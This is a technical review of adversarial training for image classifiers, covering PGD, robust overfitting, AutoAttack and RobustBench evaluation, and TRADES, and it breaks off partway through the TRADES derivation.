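# Adversarial training for image classifiers: the main methods and how they compare on benchmarks

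## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and robust overfitting

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, and a small, deliberate change to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make them return the wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the main countermeasure, creates adversarial examples against the current network at every training step and trains the network to label them correctly.

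Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, call adversarial training the most effective empirical defense available. An empirical defense is one that works in tests but has no proof behind it. Adversarially trained classifiers still get many attacked images wrong, and researchers disagree about why.

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network assign it a different label of their choosing. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network. AlexNet classified every photograph in one altered set as an ostrich, although the photographs look unchanged to a person. Random noise is much less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly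 readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes with less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. Networks trained separately on different data also misclassified many of the altered images.

### What the attacker may change

Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The related CIFAR-100 dataset has images of the same size in 100 classes.

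A claim that a classifier is robust means little until one knows what the attacker may do. The threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make. The usual one for CIFAR-10 limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest amount by which any single value moves. The limit, written ε, is 8/255 once the pixel values have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Every one of the 3,072 values may therefore move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range, and all of them may move at once. The attacker normally also has the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. (A common alternative, the ℓ2 threat model, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.)

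Three percent sounds harmless. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why it isn't, using nothing more complicated than a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, and the sign of the total decides between two classes. To raise the score, an attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Every move then pushes the same way. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score rises by

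$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n .$$

For a CIFAR-10 image $n$ is 3,072. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the score can shift by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although a typical single value contributes only 0.0003. This is enough to move an image's score from −0.5 to +0.46, across the boundary. If the attacker instead picks the directions at random, which amounts to adding noise, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then about 0.017 if all the weights are of size 0.01, some 55 times smaller. This gap widens as images get larger.

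Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are usually built from components that keep them close enough to linear for the same approach to work. They used this argument to design an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss (the number that training minimizes) with respect to each pixel value, then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. They also trained on an equal mix of ordinary and FGSM images, which reduced the error rate under FGSM on handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

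### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

FGSM takes a single step, and a network can learn to resist that step and little else. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that training on FGSM examples gave no robustness to stronger attacks when ε was large. Their remedy was to write down first what a robust classifier should achieve, and to derive the training method from that:

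$$\min_{\theta}\; \operatorname{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss, and E the average over all images the classifier might be given. The condition under the max is the ℓ∞ threat model, in which no entry of the change δ may exceed ε = 8/255 in absolute value. $\mathcal{S}$ denotes the set of all such changes. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change that increases the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images.

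Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

With the settings most common on CIFAR-10, the attack runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the allowed range, by adding to each of the 3,072 values a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255.
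2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move each value by α = 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves equally far.
3. Project: wherever a value now lies more than 8/255 from the original, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the job of Π in the formula.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the image has taken ten steps.

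For a color value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the attacker may choose anything from 92 to 108. If the random start is 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image later reverse the gradient for this value, it moves back down to 106, whereas FGSM cannot change direction.

Ten steps of PGD might fall well short of the worst-case attack. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiments don't guarantee this, and evaluators have since moved to stronger tests, especially AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

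The outer problem is easier in practice. The trainer computes the gradient of the loss at the adversarial examples and updates the weights as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem implies that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, yet the adversarial loss fell steadily in the paper's experiments. Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) puts the increase at an order of magnitude.

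### Networks and scores

Most of the networks in these experiments are WideResNets, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). A residual network consists of blocks, each of which adds its output to its input and passes on the sum. Earlier designs stacked hundreds of thin blocks, but Zagoruyko and Komodakis got better results with fewer layers and more channels in each. The name WRN-28-10 means 28 convolutional layers, ten times as wide as the thin baseline. This network has 36.5 million parameters and, with ordinary training, misclassified 4.17% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Some versions are much larger, such as the WRN-70-16 that Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues used in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), which has 267 million parameters.

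Researchers score an adversarially trained network on clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the attack has to be stated. Mądry and colleagues trained a widened residual network with seven PGD steps. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The weights and ε were the same in all three attacks, so even 45.8% is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

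### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, a large network can fit its training set perfectly and still improve on new images, or at least not get worse, so practitioners train for as long as they can. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that in adversarial training, training for longer can reduce robust accuracy on new images.

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a WideResNet of width factor 10, training for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and tracking performance on training and test images. The attack was ten-step PGD with steps of 2/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Nothing unusual happened in the first 100 epochs. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy on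 test images jumped to 56.8%. It then declined, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting. Clean accuracy did not show the decline, since it ended half a point higher than it was at the robust peak.

It appeared on every dataset they tried. The figures below convert their error rates to robust accuracy under PGD.

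| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet (large photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row calls for some caution because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of starting from scratch, and its accuracy swung widely in the final epochs. The CIFAR-10 result is much steadier, and they also varied the training setup for it. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves, but these peaked lower and still turned downward. Doubling the network's width raised the peak to 58.2% and the final figure to 51.2%, but most of the drop remained. FGSM training and TRADES, a 2019 method with a different loss function,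 overfitted in the same way.

The robust generalization gap is the difference between a network's robust accuracy on training images and on test images, and it shows how much the network has overfitted. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a smaller network, PreAct ResNet-18, was tested with ten-step PGD after 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points. With ordinary training, the corresponding gap on clean images stayed below 10 points.

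Robust overfitting still occurs. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent, the usual rule for updating weights. Its robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 was 45.8% at the best checkpoint and 41.7% at the last. Their default attack is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With Muon, a newer update rule, robust accuracy was 43.9% at the best checkpoint and 43.7% at the last, so Muon nearly eliminated the drop in that setting but had a lower peak. When they trained against two threat models at once, Muon's robust accuracy also fell, by about a point.

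*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the damage from robust overfitting to particular training images. It compares the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that were hardest for networks to classify with the 10,000 that were easiest. When the learning rate dropped, accuracy on the attacked hard images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images did not change. Removing hard images from the later part of training improved test robustness, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the network can fit the hard images only by memorizing their labels.

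Which images are too hard depends on the network. Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each of several architectures, using six training methods, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 models of an architecture got wrong even at their peak. There were 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. Mislabeling or corruption is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of them, because a bigger network can learn many of the images that a smaller one can't.

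### Early stopping and weight averaging

The simplest response to robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint from before the decline. Performance is measured during training on a validation set of held-out images, and the checkpoint that does best on them is used. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this in 2014, choosing when to stop by the error on attacked validation images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on the rest. The checkpoint they selected had a robust accuracy of 53.1% under ten-step PGD. Selecting the best checkpoint on the test set, which is not a valid way to choose a model, gave 53.3%, so a small validation set is enough.

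They then tried standard remedies for overfitting on the same architecture. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights (ℓ1 regularization) gave 47.0% robust accuracy at the end of training. Penalizing their squares (ℓ2 regularization) gave 44.8% according to the main text. An appendix table implies 48.6%, but the drop in accuracy listed in the same table is consistent with 44.8%. Cutout and mixup, two ways of altering the training images, reached about 51%, still below early stopping. Combining any of these methods with early stopping raised the 53.3% peak by at most 0.4 points.

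The one exception was more data. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. But accuracy varied so much between epochs that it averaged only 52.9% at the end of training, and choosing the right checkpoint remained essential. Rebuffi and colleagues later found that robust overfitting disappeared on a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 extra images.

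Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best checkpoint and measured 57.7% robust accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had looked like a clear advance over PGD training. The published TRADES figure also came from an early checkpoint, and TRADES lost its lead when they trained it to the end. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from differences in when people stopped training. Comparisons of methods from that period are therefore hard to interpret unless both the best and the final checkpoint are given.

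Early stopping preserves a network's peak robust test accuracy but does not raise it. It also cuts learning short. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the early-stopped network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images.

Weight averaging attacks the problem from another side. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after every update moves it slightly toward the current weights θ:

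$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta .$$

Training continues on θ, and only the evaluation uses θ′. The decay rate τ sets how far back the average reaches. Rebuffi and colleagues used 0.999, which covers about 1,000 updates, or roughly ten epochs at their batch size of 512 images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) had shown that averaging brings a network to about 50% robust accuracy under forty-step PGD early in training. Averaging adds little computation because it needs no additional attacks. But an average that reaches back ten epochs retains little of the weights from a peak fifty epochs earlier, and Rebuffi and colleagues found that the averaged weights also overfitted after the learning rate dropped, though more slowly.

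### Five diagnoses

Neither technique explains why the peak is so low, and researchers have proposed five explanations. Some blame the loss function, because plain PGD training only rewards labeling attacked images correctly and sets no explicit balance between clean and robust accuracy. Others point to unstable weights, because networks with a wide robust generalization gap tend to be those whose adversarial loss rises steeply when their weights change slightly. A third group suspects the fixed labels, which treat the class of every training image as certain and so push the network to memorize images it cannot learn. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that the training images vary too little unless they are altered or combined in the right way. The fifth explanation is that robust classification needs far more data and computing power than 50,000 small photographs and the usual training budgets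 supply.

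## How robust accuracy is measured: AutoAttack and RobustBench

Supporters of each of these explanations rely on robust accuracy figures, which are only comparable if the attacks behind them are equally strong. A network is robust on an image if no allowed change makes it return a wrong label, but checking this exactly is rarely feasible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore rely on attacks. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is because it misses changes that would have worked, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. Certification methods, which prove that an image has no adversarial example, give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

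### Gradient masking

PGD uses the gradient to set the direction in which each pixel value moves. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist within the allowed range but the gradient is of little or no use in finding them. Some defenses cause it directly, for instance by rounding the input to a few levels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. It can also occur in an ordinary network because of the loss function that PGD normally uses.

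A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and returns the class with the largest. It turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss for the correct class $y$ is $-\log p_y$. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

Suppose an image has logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four classes, the first being correct. The probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so every class contributes to the loss gradient. Multiplying all the network's logits by 200 does not change the label it returns for any image, but it reduces the second class's probability to about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. The computer therefore stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the whole gradient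 becomes zero. PGD cannot move from its starting point, so the image counts as robust.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that rounding made nearly every entry of the gradient zero in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective without changing any of the network's decisions. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes the same rounding problem in networks that were trained on voting data and often assigned one class a probability of exactly 1.

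*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses two of the standard checks for gradient masking. Robust accuracy should fall as the attacker takes more steps, and attacks that use gradients should succeed more often than attacks that don't. A network that fails either check probably has misleading gradients. Passing both is some evidence against masking, but the network may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has tried.

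### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack's settings, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes, and researchers who test their own defense have little incentive to find the most damaging ones. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the need to choose settings by running four attacks with the same settings on every network.

**APGD on cross-entropy.** APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with an automatic step size. It takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε (16/255 when ε is 8/255), and each move keeps some of the direction of the previous one. The algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved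 since. The large early steps explore the allowed range, and the smaller later ones refine the result. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, all using cross-entropy, on 43 networks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks.

**Targeted APGD on the difference-of-logits-ratio loss.** This attack replaces cross-entropy with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The basic form is

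$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{r - z_y}{s_1 - s_3},$$

where $r$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, $s_1$ the largest logit overall and $s_3$ the third largest. The numerator is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one, so the loss becomes positive exactly when the network returns a wrong label. For the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0 it equals (2 − 3)/(3 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 200 gives (400 − 600)/(600 − 200), which is again −0.5, because the factor appears above and below the line and cancels. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either, since both parts are differences. A network therefore cannot hide its gradient from this loss just by having very large logits.

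AutoAttack uses a version that aims at one particular wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)} ,$$

where $s_4$ is the fourth-largest logit. The denominator has to change because, with the original one, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever $t$ was the third-ranked class of a correctly classified image. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so it tries them all.

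**Targeted FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between the correct class and a target class, treating that boundary as flat at each step. It succeeds if the change it finds is within ε. It tries nine target classes.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not affect it. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses the network's outputs to keep the ones that bring the image closer to misclassification, for up to 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on networks with normal gradients.

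The attacks run in sequence, each on the images on which the previous ones failed. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The table gives results from Croce and Hein for the Atzmon network, two networks with ordinary adversarial training, and two other defenses from 2020, one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues. All results are for CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 for the Atzmon and Xiao networks and the almost identical 8/255 for the others.

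| Network | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
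| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

For the first two networks, targeted APGD alone broke nearly all the images that the four attacks broke together. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the other three attacks broke only 24 more images out of 10,000. The other rows show why one attack is not enough. Tested with cross-entropy APGD alone, the Pang network would have seemed the most robust classifier in existence, although targeted APGD broke every image. On the Xiao network, FAB broke no images and Square Attack was the most effective.

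Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Accuracy fell much less for networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, from 47.04% to 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and from 58% to 53.42% for that of Rice and colleagues. But even these drops are as large as the improvement that many new methods offer, so comparing one method's PGD score with another's AutoAttack score doesn't show which method is better.

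AutoAttack's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) counts up to 7,827 forward and 1,900 backward passes through the network for each image. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates that AutoAttack takes about 100 times as much computation as twenty-step PGD. Many researchers therefore use PGD to track robust accuracy during training and run AutoAttack only on the final network.

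### The rules and columns of RobustBench

Croce and colleagues created RobustBench, a public leaderboard, so that networks from different papers would face the same test. They run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves instead of copying the figure in the paper. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained weights, though they may temporarily list an entry without weights as unverified. The network must also meet three conditions:

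- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image, with no random component.
- It does not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies an image.

Defenses that don't meet these conditions usually make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, and no standard test works reliably on them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may bias research toward defenses that meet them.

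In a copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ page saved on 2 April 2026, the top entry is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. No entry is dated after 2024. The top entry's row is shown below.

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 93.68% | Clean accuracy |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 73.71% | Accuracy after all four attacks |
| Best known robust accuracy | 73.71% | The lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation |
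| AA eval. potentially unreliable | No | A warning, explained below |
| Extra data | No | Whether training used additional real images |
| Architecture | WideResNet-94-16 | Type and size of network |
| Venue | ICML 2024 | Where the paper appeared |

The "extra data" column can mislead because it does not count synthetic images. The 300 million synthetic images are mentioned only in a note under the paper's title. These notes also identify networks trained with a slightly smaller ε, combinations of several networks, and entries whose main aim was something else, such as fast training.

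Both accuracies are percentages of the full test set of 10,000 images. The leading network labels 9,368 images correctly without an attack and 7,371 under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack makes it misclassify 1,997 images in addition to the 632 it already gets wrong. A WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training, listed at the bottom of the same page, has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

### How much a small difference means

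The 10,000 test images are a sample of all the images a classifier might meet, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a network's true robust accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For $p$ = 0.55 and $n$ = 10,000, the standard error is 0.005, or half a point, so a 95% confidence interval extends about one point either way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on only 1,024 images, which raises the standard error near 55% to about 1.6 points.

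A leaderboard tests every network on the same images. When comparing two networks, many of these images cancel out because both networks are robust on them or neither is. If the first network alone is robust on $b$ of the $n$ images and the second alone on $c$, the difference in robust accuracy is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is approximately $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. If the networks were instead tested on separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and a half-point lead would be weak evidence that one network is more robust.

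Suppose one network scores 55.5% and another 55.0% on the same 10,000 images, and they disagree on 400 of them, split 225 to 175. The standard error of the difference is then √400/10,000, or 0.2 points, and the half-point lead is 2.5 times as large. If they disagree on 2,000 images, split 1,025 to 975, the standard error is about 0.45 points and the same lead could easily be chance. The leaderboard page gives only totals, so readers can't tell which case applies without comparing the results image by image. Many of the networks can be downloaded from RobustBench's public collection to do this.

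Measured robust accuracy also varies because both AutoAttack and training involve randomness. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on a WRN-28-10, the standard deviation was only 0.016 points. The leaderboard doesn't measure the variation from training, since each entry is a single trained network. A small lead may be real for that network and still disappear when somebody trains both methods again.

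### Attacks adapted to a defense

Because AutoAttack is fixed and public, researchers can design a defense that defeats it, intentionally or not. The usual response is an adaptive attack, which is tailored to how a particular defense works. RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks. If one lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the "best known" column shows the lower figure, and RobustBench ranks models by that column.

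The clearest case is MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training. It adds an operation that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their averages, on the theory that adversarial changes work largely through such deviations. Applied to the leading WideResNet-94-16, it raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been a record. But wherever the operation sets a deviation to zero, it also blocks the gradient. The adapted attack combined APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the real network forward but replaces the operation with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Under this attack, the modified network scored 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%.

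The same thing happened to two other networks with MeanSparse, one of them on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 page, as archived on 3 April 2026. A 2021 defense that attached a neural ODE block to a WideResNet-70-16 from Rebuffi and colleagues fared worse. A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. For this defense, the evaluators also used APGD to create adversarial examples against the original network and tried them on the modified one.

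| Modified network | AutoAttack | Best known | Best known for the unmodified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Each modification appeared to raise robust accuracy by one to five points under AutoAttack, but the modified network scored lower than the original when the attack was adapted to the change.

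AutoAttack warns about some of these cases. The warning appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since an attack without gradients should find little that they missed. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning because of the Xiao network, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. When they ran Square Attack on that network with 30 random restarts instead of one, its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The neural ODE entry also has the warning, but the MeanSparse entries don't, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a score is right, particularly for an unusual architecture.

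### Newer attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks

Corrections this large all concern networks with unusual components. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, attacks published since 2020 have changed very little.

The MALT attack chooses its target classes better than AutoAttack does. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but a class with a lower logit may be easier to reach if its logit rises faster as the image changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore rank wrong classes by the gap between their logit and the correct class's, divided by the size of the difference between the two logits' gradients. A gap of 3 that closes at a rate of 3 per unit of change takes 1 unit to close, while a gap of 2 that closes at a rate of 1 takes 2 units. On nine networks from RobustBench, robust accuracy under MALT was at most 0.07 points below the AutoAttack figure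 on CIFAR-100 and 0.06 points below it on ImageNet, and the attack ran about 3.5 and 5 times faster, respectively. Better targeting cannot help on CIFAR-10, because AutoAttack already tries every wrong class there.

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested ten leading RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10. Their attack raises the difference between the probability of the strongest wrong class and that of the correct class. Combined with a targeted version of APGD, it gave robust accuracies 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's in a quarter of the time. Combining 17 attacks lowered the scores of the nine single networks by 0.07 to 0.18 points and left their order unchanged. The remaining entry, a mixture of two networks, fell 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%, and dropped from third place to fifth. RobustBench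 still listed it at 68.06% in April 2026, so the "best known" column does not include every published result.

AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench. Adversarially trained networks can still show gradient masking. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, Li and colleagues found it in networks trained with TRADES, for certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight TRADES gives to robustness.

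Shortcuts in running AutoAttack now distort scores for ordinary networks more than its remaining weaknesses do. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save time. Its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same networks, a difference several times the correction that Xie and colleagues obtained for any single network with 17 attacks. The paper discloses the shortcuts and tests all its networks the same way, so its own comparisons hold, but its scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard.

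## The view that the loss function matters most: PGD training, TRADES and MART

Training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce the loss, so robust accuracy may be low because the loss measures the wrong thing. Plain PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, minimizes the cross-entropy $-\log f_y(x')$, where $x'$ is an adversarial example made from an image $x$ and $f_y(x')$ is the probability the network gives the correct class $y$.

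Adversarial training aims to reduce the share of images that an attacker can push into the wrong class. Gradient descent can't minimize this share directly, because each image either counts as an error or doesn't, and a slight change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Training therefore needs a smooth substitute. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) argued in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that cross-entropy on attacked images may be a loose substitute and may not capture the balance between clean and robust accuracy. They derived another loss, TRADES, by splitting the error into parts.

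### Deriving TRADES

The robust error is the share of images that the network gets wrong under the worst allowed change. Some of these it gets wrong even without an attack, and their share is the natural error. The rest it gets right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change carries them across. Their share is the boundary error, so

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} .$$

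Based on the RobustBench scores saved on 2 April 2026, the original network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%. The boundary error is more than three quarters of the two combined.

Reducing either natural error or robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the images are points on a line, cut into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can move any point into a neighboring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong on half of them, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is only 50%.

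To turn the split into a loss, take two classes labeled +1 and −1 and a network that returns one score, $f(x)$, whose sign gives the class. An image adds to the boundary error if $f(x)$ has the right sign and some allowed $x'$ gets the opposite sign. Dropping the requirement that $f(x)$ be right can only increase the count, and it removes the label from the condition. All that matters now is whether some $x'$ makes the product $f(x)f(x')$ zero or negative. The next step replaces this yes-or-no test with a smooth function φ that is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or negative. The average of φ cannot be smaller than the boundary error, and gradient descent can reduce it. With a similar replacement for the natural error, Zhang and colleagues proved that for every λ > 0

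$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \operatorname{E}\max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier could have, $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average of $\phi(f(x)y)$, and $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ is the lowest possible value of that average. The function $\psi^{-1}$, which depends on φ, converts excess loss into excess error.

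For more than two classes, the usual form of TRADES has cross-entropy in the first term and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second. With β in place of 1/λ, the loss for one image is

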